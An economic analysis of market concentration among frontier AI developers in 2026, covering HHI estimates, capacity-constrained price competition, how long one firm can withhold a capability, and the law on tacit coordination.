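The index for AI compute depends heavily on whether it covers only frontier developers or everyone who uses AI chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute developers used in December 2025. The right-hand columns use an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100e running.

| Developer | Share of the five developers' compute | Points | Share of all running AI compute | Points |
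|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 806 | 10.9% | 118 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 664 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 266 | 6.3% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.1% | 102 | 3.9% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 2,215 | 38.3% | 325 |

The index is about 2,200 among the five developers alone, the same as in a market of between four and five equal-sized firms. If the market is all AI compute, the five contribute only a little over 300 points.

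A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the index by twice the product of their shares. On the narrow measure, the increase would be 2 × 28.4 × 19.4, or about 1,100 points, far more than the agencies need to presume that a merger is illegal. On the broad measure, it would be about 160 points, in a market where the index is well below 1,800.

Neither measure describes a market in the legal sense, because developers don't sell most of this compute. The narrow measure is a better guide to how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

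Measuring by ownership gives a figure between the two. Google had 25 per cent of the world's AI compute, which contributes 620 points, and Meta's share adds about 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had 35 per cent, which contributes about 410 points if they are the same size and about 610 if one of them has two-thirds of their total. Together, the five hyperscalers contribute roughly 1,200 to 1,400 points. The other owners are mostly much smaller, so the full index is probably below 1,800. Google's 25 per cent is well below the share American courts require for monopoly power.

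### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
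| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

These are slight underestimates, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small firms that the sources report only as a group. The error is at most 100 points for packaging, where TSMC's 90 per cent share contributes 8,100.

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to many developers' models. The largest provider there had 19 per cent of use, and Chinese developers together had about two-thirds. Customers who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch, so they aren't typical. The cloud figure is also flawed because it covers ordinary business computing as well as AI.

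Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips but puts the share of the leading company, Nvidia, at about 86 per cent, which alone would add about 7,400 points to the index. If a court measured share by computing power and counted the TPUs Google uses itself, Nvidia's share would be at most about 80 per cent, and counting Amazon's and Huawei's chips would lower it further.

Based on market share alone, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would therefore have the most trouble denying that they have monopoly power. Nvidia has the best argument that its position may not last, now that companies other than Google are starting to buy TPUs, while ASML has no comparable competitor.

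Akimitsu overstates the limits of antitrust law in arguing that it can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands. Nvidia is American, and US antitrust law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct harms American commerce. But a court can't do much about a company that is the only supplier because nobody else has managed to build the product.

Concentration among suppliers also matters more when the input is a large part of the buyer's costs. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of the buyer's costs, a small percentage rise in its price raises total costs by about θ times that percentage. Akimitsu's example of a very small θ is gallium, a metal used in some chips and produced almost entirely in China. Doubling its price would barely affect the cost of a chip, but losing the supply could stop production. Compute, by contrast, made up more than half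 of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter, so a 10 per cent rise in its price would have raised the company's total costs by almost 6 per cent.

### Two developers earn most of the revenue

The market for AI models looks much more concentrated when measured by revenue than by usage. Suppose an expensive model handles 20 per cent of all tokens at $30 per million and cheap models handle the rest at $1 per million. The expensive model then earns 88 per cent of the revenue.

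Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $80 billion in early May 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of the investor Brad Gerstner's comments on the *All-In* podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that puts Anthropic at $47 billion in May, which leaves about $33 billion for OpenAI.

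Those two shares alone give an index of about 5,150. Counting other developers would lower it, but they would need combined revenue of at least $55 billion a year to bring it below 1,800. That looks unlikely, so the market is probably highly concentrated by revenue.

The same figures show how quickly shares can change. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from 30 per cent (about $9 billion) at the start of the year to 59 per cent by May. If OpenAI had a strong position at the end of 2025, that position did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it in revenue within about five months.

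### Why concentration is not market power

Akimitsu repeats two standard warnings about such figures. Steven Berry and co-authors argued in 2019 that economists should not infer market power directly from concentration. Carl Shapiro pointed out the same year that competition can itself make a market more concentrated, as efficient firms win customers. Both thought assessing market power required a close study of each market.

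Hovenkamp explains what that study should look for. A firm can raise the market price by selling less only if customers have few alternatives and competitors can't quickly sell more. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner put this into a formula in 1981:

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = *s* / (ε + (1 − *s*)η)

The left-hand side is the firm's profit margin, where *P* is the price and *MC* is the cost of one more unit. The firm's share is *s*, and the other two terms measure how strongly customers (ε) and competitors (η) respond to a price change.

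Suppose ε is 1.5. A firm with 60 per cent of the market can sustain a margin of 40 per cent if its competitors can't expand at all (η = 0), but only 17 per cent if η is 5. A firm with 25 per cent of the market can also reach 17 per cent if its competitors can't expand. The formula assumes that competitors accept the market price, so it is only a rough guide for a market with a few large firms.

Competitors' capacity is unusually important in AI. Hovenkamp notes that digital companies can usually add customers at almost no cost, and that a plaintiff claiming otherwise would have to prove it. This would be easier to prove about AI developers in 2026, since they ration their best models and order new compute more than a year ahead. A compute shortage therefore gives every large developer more power than its market share suggests, because rivals can't easily take on its customers.

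Competitors have one quick way to expand: they can move chips from research to serving customers. A developer that uses 40 per cent of its compute to serve customers could raise that share to 50 per cent and serve 25 per cent more demand. If Anthropic tried to raise prices by selling less, OpenAI and Google could use some of their research chips to win its customers.

### Prices and margins

Margins look like the best direct evidence of monopoly power. In mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue from serving its models was more than three times the usual cost of the compute it used to serve them. By comparison, Hovenkamp cites a study that found prices in American manufacturing averaged 40 to 50 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit.

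But Anthropic couldn't get much extra compute at the usual price in 2026. It paid SpaceX an estimated $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, and on that compute, revenue of $50 million per megawatt is only 25 to 100 per cent above cost. Because chips were scarce, SpaceX received much of the difference as their owner.

SpaceX could charge these prices without a large share of the market. In mid-2026 its Memphis sites had less than 7 per cent as much compute as the world had bought by the end of 2025. A firm that small can raise the market price only a little by holding chips back, and SpaceX was renting its chips out and adding more, so its high price is mostly a scarcity rent.

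Anthropic wasn't restricting its output either. It bought expensive short-term compute to serve more customers, even though this contributed to its third-quarter loss. The loss makes it hard to argue that the company was already collecting monopoly profits, but it doesn't rule out monopoly power, because Anthropic chose to spend much of its income on research.

The evidence from model prices is mixed. Anthropic could charge about four times as much for Mythos Preview as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that some customers saw no good substitute. But SemiAnalysis reported in December that falling prices were offsetting some of the growth in use. If prices keep falling as new data centres open, the shortage probably caused the high margins of mid-2026.

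Developers also charge different customers different prices, for example by charging more for faster answers. The judge in the *Meta* case accepted that such pricing shows some market power, but not monopoly power, because firms with many competitors do it too.

Hovenkamp has a more basic objection to relying on margins. Two firms in the same market can both have high margins. One court has allowed a case to proceed on the theory that several firms each had monopoly power. Hovenkamp thinks that theory contradicts the meaning of monopoly, and that courts should automatically dismiss cases against firms with less than half of the market. Under that rule, high margins at both Anthropic and OpenAI would be evidence of an oligopoly.

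### Switching and new competitors

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, so in principle its customers can leave fairly easily. But a company that switches may have to test a new model, rewrite its instructions and get approval from its security staff. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that European competition authorities have listed switching costs as one way customers could become locked in.

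Anthropic's customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers when the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The company's best models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, yet its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July. Customers may have been locked in, or Anthropic's older models may have been good enough for most of their work.

New companies can enter the market with open-weight models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave two examples in July, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained it further on their own data, which avoided the cost of creating a model from scratch.

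This kind of entry puts more pressure on the price of ordinary models than on the price of the best ones. Entering at the frontier is much harder. xAI, founded in 2023, quickly built up a large supply of compute but later rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, evidently because it found buying chips easier than winning enough customers to use them.

### Is Anthropic becoming a monopoly?

Sacks has claimed that Anthropic is on course to become the most powerful monopoly in history. According to Shortform's summary of the 8 May episode of *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, Sacks compared Anthropic's growth to the rise of Standard Oil, which controlled most American oil refining in the late nineteenth century.

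When Sacks made the comparison, Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in just over four months. Projections of $1 trillion in revenue by 2027 also came up on the podcast. Growth has since been much slower, and Anthropic's own projection for 2028 is about a fifth of that.

Anthropic's share was also too low for the claim to be true today. If OpenAI's sales at the end of July were still $33 billion, as in May, Anthropic's $65 billion gave it at most 66 per cent of the market, and including other developers would lower that figure. Its share would have reached 75 per cent only if all its competitors together had earned less than $22 billion. An American court would probably find its share too small or too recent. A European authority might be more interested, because a share of 45 or 50 per cent can be enough for dominance.

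A plaintiff could try to define a narrower market, such as AI models for writing software, where Anthropic is especially strong. Anthropic would answer that OpenAI sells coding models too, and that Cursor built one from an open-weight model.

Part of Sacks's argument is about future regulation. He thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily comply with, which would remove start-ups and open-weight models from the market. He said in July that the company "doesn't want to have the competition." If Congress passed such rules, a monopoly could become more likely, but antitrust law would offer little protection because American courts generally allow companies to lobby for laws that hurt their competitors.

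Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending. Such exemptions help start-ups that stay small, but a company trying to reach the frontier would soon lose them.

The investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast that month that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reports that Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly addressed the story. Amodei did write that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies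 will exist.

Baker's story is second-hand, and nobody who heard the alleged remark has confirmed it publicly. If someone did, the remark might help show intent in a case of attempted monopolisation, which the Sherman Act also forbids. The plaintiff would still have to prove that Anthropic had acted improperly and had a dangerous probability of gaining monopoly power. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That claim doesn't require any of them to be a monopolist.

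## What changes when several firms hold the same capability?

If only one firm has a capability, it can set the price, choose who gets access, and delay release without a competitor overtaking it. A second firm with the same capability weakens all three powers, but how much depends on how many customers it can serve. When chips are scarce enough, customers can end up paying a monopolist's price even though several firms compete for their business.

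### What only a sole holder can do

Suppose one developer has the only model that can reliably find security flaws in large programs. The developer can charge as much as customers are willing to pay. It can turn away a bank, a foreign government or a competing developer, none of which can get the capability elsewhere. It can also keep the model to itself for a year, giving up that year's sales without losing them to a competitor.

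Once a second developer has an equally good model, a customer that one refuses can go to the other. This also weakens access limits that a developer sets for safety. If one developer sells only to vetted security teams and the other sells to anyone, attackers will use the second. Anthropic's limits on Mythos could keep that model's level of hacking skill from attackers only while no other developer sold an equally capable model without such limits.

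A competitor can end a firm's control over access or timing with a single release. Control over price usually weakens more slowly, because the competitor needs enough chips to win a significant share of customers.

### How the price falls as firms enter

Economists often study markets with a few sellers using a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking the other firms' quantities as given, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Let demand be

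*P* = 100 − *Q*

where *P* is the price and *Q* is the total sold in a year, and let each unit cost 20 to supply. If the other firms sell *X*, a firm that sells *q* earns (80 − *X* − *q*)*q*. It earns the most by selling (80 − *X*)/2. When *n* identical firms all follow this rule, each sells 80/(*n* + 1).

| Firms | Total sold | Price | Profit per firm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
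| 2 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 711 | 1,422 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 178 | 889 |
| 10 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 53 | 529 |

Adding a second firm lowers the price by 13.3, while adding a fifth lowers it by only 2.7. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model of AI suppliers. Most of the change came when a monopoly became a small oligopoly, and going from ten firms to twenty-five made little difference.

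### Why capacity matters when firms set prices

AI developers publish prices and let customers decide how much to buy, which doesn't look like Cournot's model. If two firms sold identical products, could each serve every customer and competed only on price, they would undercut each other until the price reached the cost of 20, so two firms would be enough to remove all the extra profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

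*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that this changes if firms must build their capacity first. In the model, two firms choose their capacities at the same time, see what the other has built, and then set prices. Customers buy from the cheaper firm until it is full, and the rest go to the other. The only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's, with a price of 46.7 in this example. A full firm gains nothing by cutting its price, because it can't serve the customers it would win. Each firm foresees this and limits how much it builds.

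The order of decisions is similar in AI. Anthropic orders compute more than a year ahead and sets most of its prices later. Dario Amodei said in an early 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a developer first decides how much compute to buy, and that demand then determines how much of it serves customers and how much is left for research.

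Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their model to describe any important market accurately. They noted that real competition has more than two stages, and that their result depends partly on which customers the firm with the lower price serves first. *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield Cournot outcomes* later extended the result to any number of identical firms, each naming a price at which it would sell its whole capacity.

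Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, also let firms produce beyond their capacity at an extra cost per unit. Cournot's result still holds if that extra cost is higher than the Cournot price. Short-term compute from SpaceX costs two or three times the usual price, which would be 40 to 60 in the example. That range is above the Cournot price for five firms (33.3), but its lower end is below the price for two (46.7). Developers that can find extra chips cheaply, perhaps by taking them from less valuable research, may therefore compete harder on price than in Cournot's model.

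### A monopoly price without a monopolist

If there are only enough chips to serve 40 units a year, and the firms split them equally, the price is 60 whether there is one firm, two or five.

Suppose two firms can each supply at most 20 units, and both charge 60, the price at which they just sell all 40. A firm gains nothing by charging less, because it already sells everything it can. If it charged more, it would sell fewer than 20 units, but with the other firm selling 20, it would rather sell 30. Kreps and Scheinkman proved that two firms with small enough capacities will both charge the price at which they just sell all their capacity.

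Five firms would earn 320 each, or 1,600 in total, the same as the monopolist. The monopolist's earnings are monopoly profit because it would sell only 40 even if it had more chips, while the five firms' earnings are a scarcity rent because each would sell more if it could.

The developers may not keep that money. If they had to sign new leases for their chips during the shortage, they would bid against each other until a unit of compute cost close to 60, and the chip owners would collect nearly all the 1,600. A developer keeps the gain only on chips it secured beforehand at a lower price. Anthropic is in both positions, since it has long contracts with the cloud companies but pays SpaceX a much higher price.

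Amodei's account of profit in the interview fits this. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay $150 billion, which leaves $50 billion of profit. He said developers make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Profit from underestimated demand is at least partly a scarcity rent, and competitors can reduce it once their new chips arrive.

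### Different remedies

A single firm with enough chips to serve 80 units charges a price of 60, and so do five firms that can serve only 40 units between them, but the same policy affects the two markets differently.

| Change | One firm that can serve 80 | Five firms that can serve 40 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many firms share the same chips | Price falls to 46.7 | Price stays at 60 |
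| The existing firms get chips for 20 more units | Price stays at 60 | Price falls to 40 |
| The government caps the price at 40 | Sales rise from 40 to 60 | Sales stay at 40, though customers want 60 |

Breaking up a large developer would therefore do little to lower prices during a shortage. New chip factories, faster permits and more electricity would help more. A price cap would leave customers queuing for the same number of chips, much as usage limits do now. If a monopolist would leave extra chips idle, adding chips would help only if a newcomer owned them. A newcomer that could serve 20 units would bring the monopolist's price down from 60 to 50.

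Governments could also tax the extra profit. Nayebi calculates that large profits at a few AI firms would make it easier to fund broad payments to the public, but warns that concentration can raise switching costs and leave users dependent on a few suppliers.

Idle chips would be good evidence of monopoly, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. A monopolist that plans ahead builds only enough capacity for the restricted output it intends to sell, so its data centres are as busy as they would be in a real shortage. A better test is whether firms keep building when the price is far above the cost of new capacity. In 2026 developers and chip owners were ordering new compute about as fast as suppliers could deliver it, which points to a shortage.

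Profit margins give some further evidence. In Cournot's model, the average margin as a share of the price is

(HHI / 10,000) / ε

where ε is again customers' response to price. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue in May gave an HHI of about 5,150. If ε is 1.5, the two should have had an average margin of 34 per cent. Anthropic's margin on serving was 70 to 80 per cent at the usual price of compute but only 20 to 50 per cent at SpaceX's prices, so the shortage could account for much of the difference. But the value of ε is a guess, and a margin of 75 per cent would also fit the model if ε were about 0.7.

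### Amodei's three or four providers

Amodei told the podcast that he did not expect AI to become a monopoly and predicted "three, maybe four" providers, as in cloud computing. He said monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, whereas high entry costs tend to leave a market with a few firms. A new competitor with $100 billion to spend, he argued, might still fail to match the incumbents' skills, and its entry would lower the profits it hoped to earn.

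The Cournot example shows how entry costs limit the number of firms. If each firm must also spend 300 a year on research, three firms can cover it, because each earns 400 before that cost. A fourth would stay out, because with four firms each would earn only 256. If research cost 200, the market could support four firms. A larger market can also support more firms. If demand grew to *P* = 140 − *Q* and research still cost 300, the market could support five.

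The price would be 40 with three firms and 36 with four, about twice the cost of supplying a unit. Amodei likewise expected margins to be neither zero nor astronomical.

He also expected AI models to differ more than cloud services do, since Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things. Differences of this kind raise prices. Suppose two firms' products are only partial substitutes, so that a unit sold by one lowers the other's price by half as much as its own:

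*P*₁ = 100 − *q*₁ − ½*q*₂

Each firm then charges 52 instead of 46.7. If the products didn't compete at all, each would charge 60. Having three other models on the market may do little to protect a customer who needs the only one that is good at a particular job.

The podcast's host thought profits would last only as long as developers kept making progress, because a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is. The host also pointed out that new AI methods spread unusually fast. Amodei accepted that existing developers might lose their advantage if AI systems could build new models by themselves, but he expected this to happen only in the more distant future and to weaken established firms across the whole economy.

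Amodei's forecast of three or four providers is plausible as a count of frontier developers, though he runs one of the likely providers and has an interest in the market not looking like a monopoly. It describes revenue less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI earned far more than the others in 2026. Three or four firms of very different sizes would keep prices higher than the same number of equally sized firms.

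### How long one firm can withhold a capability

A developer can delay its own release for as long as it likes, but it can't stop a competitor from releasing the same capability. Suppose one developer reaches a capability today and waits *a* months to release it. Another reaches it *L* months later and waits *b* months. The public gets it after whichever is shorter:

*a* or *L* + *b*

If the second developer releases immediately, *b* is zero and the first can keep the capability from the public for at most *L* months, the length of its lead. With a three-month lead, if the first developer waits six months, public access is delayed by only three. The delay is longer only if the second developer also holds back, whether by agreement, by choice or because of a government order.

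Each additional firm with the capability makes a long delay less likely. If each developer has an 80 per cent chance of deciding to withhold a dangerous model for a year, the chance that all of them do so is 64 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with four. This assumes that they decide independently. Developers that worry about the same risk, or answer to the same government, are more likely to make the same choice.

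A careful developer can therefore rely on its own restraint only while its lead lasts. It can use that time, for example, to let software companies repair flaws before attackers get a similar model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

### When two developers found the same proof

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. There are 2^*n* combinations to try. The hypothesis said that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In the method OpenAI published, the exponent grows roughly like

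*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

As *n* increases, this becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, in a manuscript dated 25 October, and Anthropic posted its own within about a day. If OpenAI's model found the proof after Anthropic's did, Anthropic's lead was at most nine days.

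Neither company could have kept the result secret for long, because the other also had it. Outsiders caught up almost immediately. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

The case provides no evidence about price, because the method has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method simply tries every combination for any input a computer could hold. Its value is theoretical, since many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

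This case also shows that outsiders gain little when both companies with a capability use it only internally. Anyone could read the proofs, but nobody outside the two companies could give either model a different problem. Because two developers had the capability, neither could keep this discovery to itself, but there was still no market for the models.

If two developers have equally good internal models and use them to improve AI, they may keep pace with each other while everyone else falls further behind. Because outsiders can't see the capability, they may not know it is possible or try to match it.

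A shortage of chips does little to prevent this kind of use. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens of output to find the core method, which would cost $1,750 at Mythos Preview's list price of $125 per million. This excludes failed attempts and the cost of creating the model, but a company that already has such a model can make important discoveries with a tiny fraction of the compute it would need to serve the public.

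### The pressure to release early

Rivalry can also push developers to publish or release before they are ready. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. A week later, having used about 10,000 AI agents at a cost of millions of dollars, the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the problem.

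The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Their results came out in a "hastily published" version, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, along with a complaint about OpenAI's conduct. The race brought the results out sooner but produced a dispute over credit. OpenAI took more care over its October results, asking outside experts to organise groups to study them and to advise on how to release them, as OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains.

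Rushing a model is riskier than rushing a proof, because mathematicians can correct a mistaken proof, but a developer can't undo the harm people have already done with an unsafe model or recall an open-weight one.

The pressure comes from losing a temporary lead as well as from lost sales. In the Cournot example, a month's delay costs a sole holder 133 in profit but costs one of two competing firms only 59. However, a permanent sole holder that spends a month on testing can still charge 60 in every later month, while a developer with a three-month lead uses up a third of the time in which it can charge that much. If it waits longer than its lead, customers may choose the competitor and stay there.

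Developers sometimes hold back despite competitive pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had strong competitors, and Anthropic delayed its next training run while OpenAI was close behind. A developer may also fear that an unsafe release will drive customers to a competitor, a risk that would worry a sole holder less.

### A lead that every new model renews

A developer could stay slightly ahead for years by releasing a better model each time the others catch up. Other firms would soon match each new capability, but by then the developer would have a newer one that they lacked.

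A firm that keeps its lead over competitors has lasting but limited power over price. For example, a task might be worth $100 to a customer using the leader's newest model and $70 using a competitor's older one, which costs $20. The customer would gain $50 by using the older model, so the leader can charge at most $50. Once the competitor catches up, its model also makes the task worth $100, but the leader releases one that makes it worth $130. If the competitor still charges $20, the customer would gain $80 from its model, so the leader can again charge at most $50. Without a competitor, the leader could have charged up to $100 and then $130.

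The leader's premium depends on how much better its model is, not on how many months ahead it is, so a lead of the same length can be worth more if progress speeds up. If the older model had been worth only $40 in the first round, the leader could have charged $80.

The leader can also keep the models available to the public permanently behind its own best model, but only by as much as it leads its rivals. In 2025 the top position passed between OpenAI and Google, so that year's record doesn't show any one developer renewing its lead indefinitely. If one did keep renewing its lead for several years, counting the firms that had matched its older models would greatly understate its power.

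### Customers who can't easily leave

A competing model gives little protection to customers who would find it expensive to switch. In the two-firm market with a price of 46.7, if switching costs existing customers the equivalent of 10 per unit, their supplier can charge them up to 56.7 before they leave. If switching costs 13.3 or more per unit, the supplier can charge them 60, the same as a monopolist.

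This works only if the supplier can charge existing customers more than new ones, as it can when it negotiates each contract separately. New customers still have a choice, and suppliers may offer them low prices that they hope to raise later. Businesses that already use several developers' models can move work between them at much lower cost.

Short leads can make customers less willing to switch. If switching costs as much as a month's bill and the competitor's model would save 20 per cent, the customer needs five months to recover the cost. The customer has little reason to switch if it expects its current supplier to catch up in three months.

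### Rivals without enough chips

A firm may have as good a model as its competitor's but too few chips to serve many customers. If one firm can supply 40 units and its competitor only 5, the larger firm makes the most profit by selling 37.5, and the price is 57.5, only slightly below the monopoly price of 60. If the competitor could supply 20, the price would be 50.

Price competition helps customers only a little when one firm is much larger than the other. Kreps and Scheinkman found that the larger firm earns as much as it would by letting the smaller firm sell all it has capacity for, then acting as a monopolist towards the remaining customers. Both firms vary their prices to stay unpredictable, and the larger one tends to charge more. Because the larger firm could take nearly all of the smaller firm's customers, the smaller firm has more to fear from being undercut, and the larger one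 doesn't need to undercut as aggressively.

The number of developers with a capability, or of open-weight models that match it, can be a misleading measure of competition, because competitors' serving capacity is what limits the leader's price. A chip owner that also develops models could keep the price high by denying chips to a competitor whose model is just as good.

A chip shortage also changes the effect of withholding. If the larger firm withheld its model, the smaller one could still release the capability, but it could supply only 5 units, at a price of 95. The customers who valued it most would get it, and everyone else would have to wait until the larger firm released its model or the smaller one got more chips.

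## Can a few firms together hold a monopolist's power?

A few firms can share a monopolist's power without an agreement if each avoids undercutting the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little sign of this in 2026, when prices were falling and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within months. An open agreement to slow AI down for safety reasons looks more likely than unspoken cooperation to keep prices high. Such an agreement would also be a harder case for antitrust law, because it might prevent serious harm.

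### Acting alike without an agreement

Tacit coordination means that firms keep prices high without discussing it, because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. In the Cournot example, two competing firms earn 711 each at a price of 46.7. If each sold only 20 units, the price would rise to the monopoly level of 60 and each would earn 800. One firm could then cheat by selling 30 units, which would lower the price to 50 but raise its own profit to 900. If the other firm responded by competing normally from then on, the cheating firm would earn 100 more once and 89 less in every later period than if it had kept coordinating.

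Cheating pays if future profits matter little. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit that arrives after the other firms have had time to respond. Coordination among *n* identical firms can last only if

δ ≥ (*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Firms | Profit each while coordinating | Profit from cheating once | Profit each after coordination ends | Lowest δ that prevents cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
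| 2 | 800 | 900 | 711 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 533 | 711 | 400 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 400 | 625 | 256 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 320 | 576 | 178 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 160 | 484 | 53 | 0.75 |

The speed of the response matters more than the number of firms. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and there is a 40 per cent chance each year that a new model ends the extra profits. If competitors need a year to respond, the discount factor δ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, which is high enough for two firms but not for three. If they can respond within a month, δ is about 0.95, which is high enough even for ten.

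AI developers can change their prices in days, but they order compute more than a year ahead. They could therefore coordinate on prices more easily than on how much capacity to build.

### The Airtours conditions

The best-known legal test for tacit coordination comes from a European merger case about package holidays. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its competitor First Choice, because three large operators would have been left with about 80 per cent of the market. The Commission feared that all three would hold back capacity. The EU's General Court overturned the decision in 2002 and said that the Commission had to prove three things:

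- Each firm can see what the others are doing well enough to notice cheating.
- Each firm has a lasting reason not to cheat, because the others can retaliate.
- Neither customers nor competitors outside the group can undo the result.

Frontier AI has few enough sellers for shared monopoly power to be a reasonable worry, but developers can see only part of what their competitors do. They publish prices for customers who pay by usage but negotiate privately with large customers. Satellite images and investor filings show a lot about new data centres, but not how a developer divides its chips between research and customers. In *Airtours*, the court thought operators would struggle to observe one another's capacity plans.

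Developers could become better able to monitor each other's progress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for such limits. If every developer regularly published its results, regulators could check whether anyone had broken a safety limit, but developers could also check whether a rival had broken a tacit agreement to slow down.

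Retaliation would be easy when chips are plentiful, because a developer could cut its prices and move research chips to serving customers. In a shortage it has fewer chips to spare. Developers also have less reason to coordinate in a shortage, because prices are already high.

Firms outside the group are the biggest obstacle to coordination. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept prices high, Google could use its own chips to win their customers, and cloud companies could sell cheap access to open-weight models. Some customers are also potential competitors. Meta has its own models and chips, and Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was at one point rumoured to account for as much as 10 per cent of Anthropic's business.

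The developers don't appear to have coordinated to limit capacity in 2026 either, since they were ordering compute about as fast as suppliers could deliver it. Coordination on releases is harder to rule out. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn, but each gave its own safety reasons, and competitors can make similar choices without coordinating.

### What the law says about silent coordination

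American law mostly permits tacit coordination. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a plaintiff has to prove some kind of agreement. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, citing the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, that courts have rejected the view that tacit coordination is enough. Section 2, on monopolisation, offers plaintiffs little help because most courts doubt that several firms can share a monopoly. The antitrust agencies' best opportunity to act is before coordination begins, when they can block a merger that would make it easier.

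EU law goes further by forbidding abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings", so several firms can be collectively dominant even if none is dominant alone. In 2005 the General Court applied the *Airtours* conditions outside merger law, in a case about football agents. But collective dominance is legal in itself, so the Commission would still have to prove an abuse, and such cases are rare.

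### Shared investors

A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to take that competitor's customers. Suppose Google and Anthropic were the only two firms in the Cournot example, and Google counted its 14 per cent share of Anthropic's profit as its own. Google would sell 24.1 units instead of 26.7, Anthropic would sell 28, and the price would rise from 46.7 to 48.0, or about 3 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for a full monopoly.

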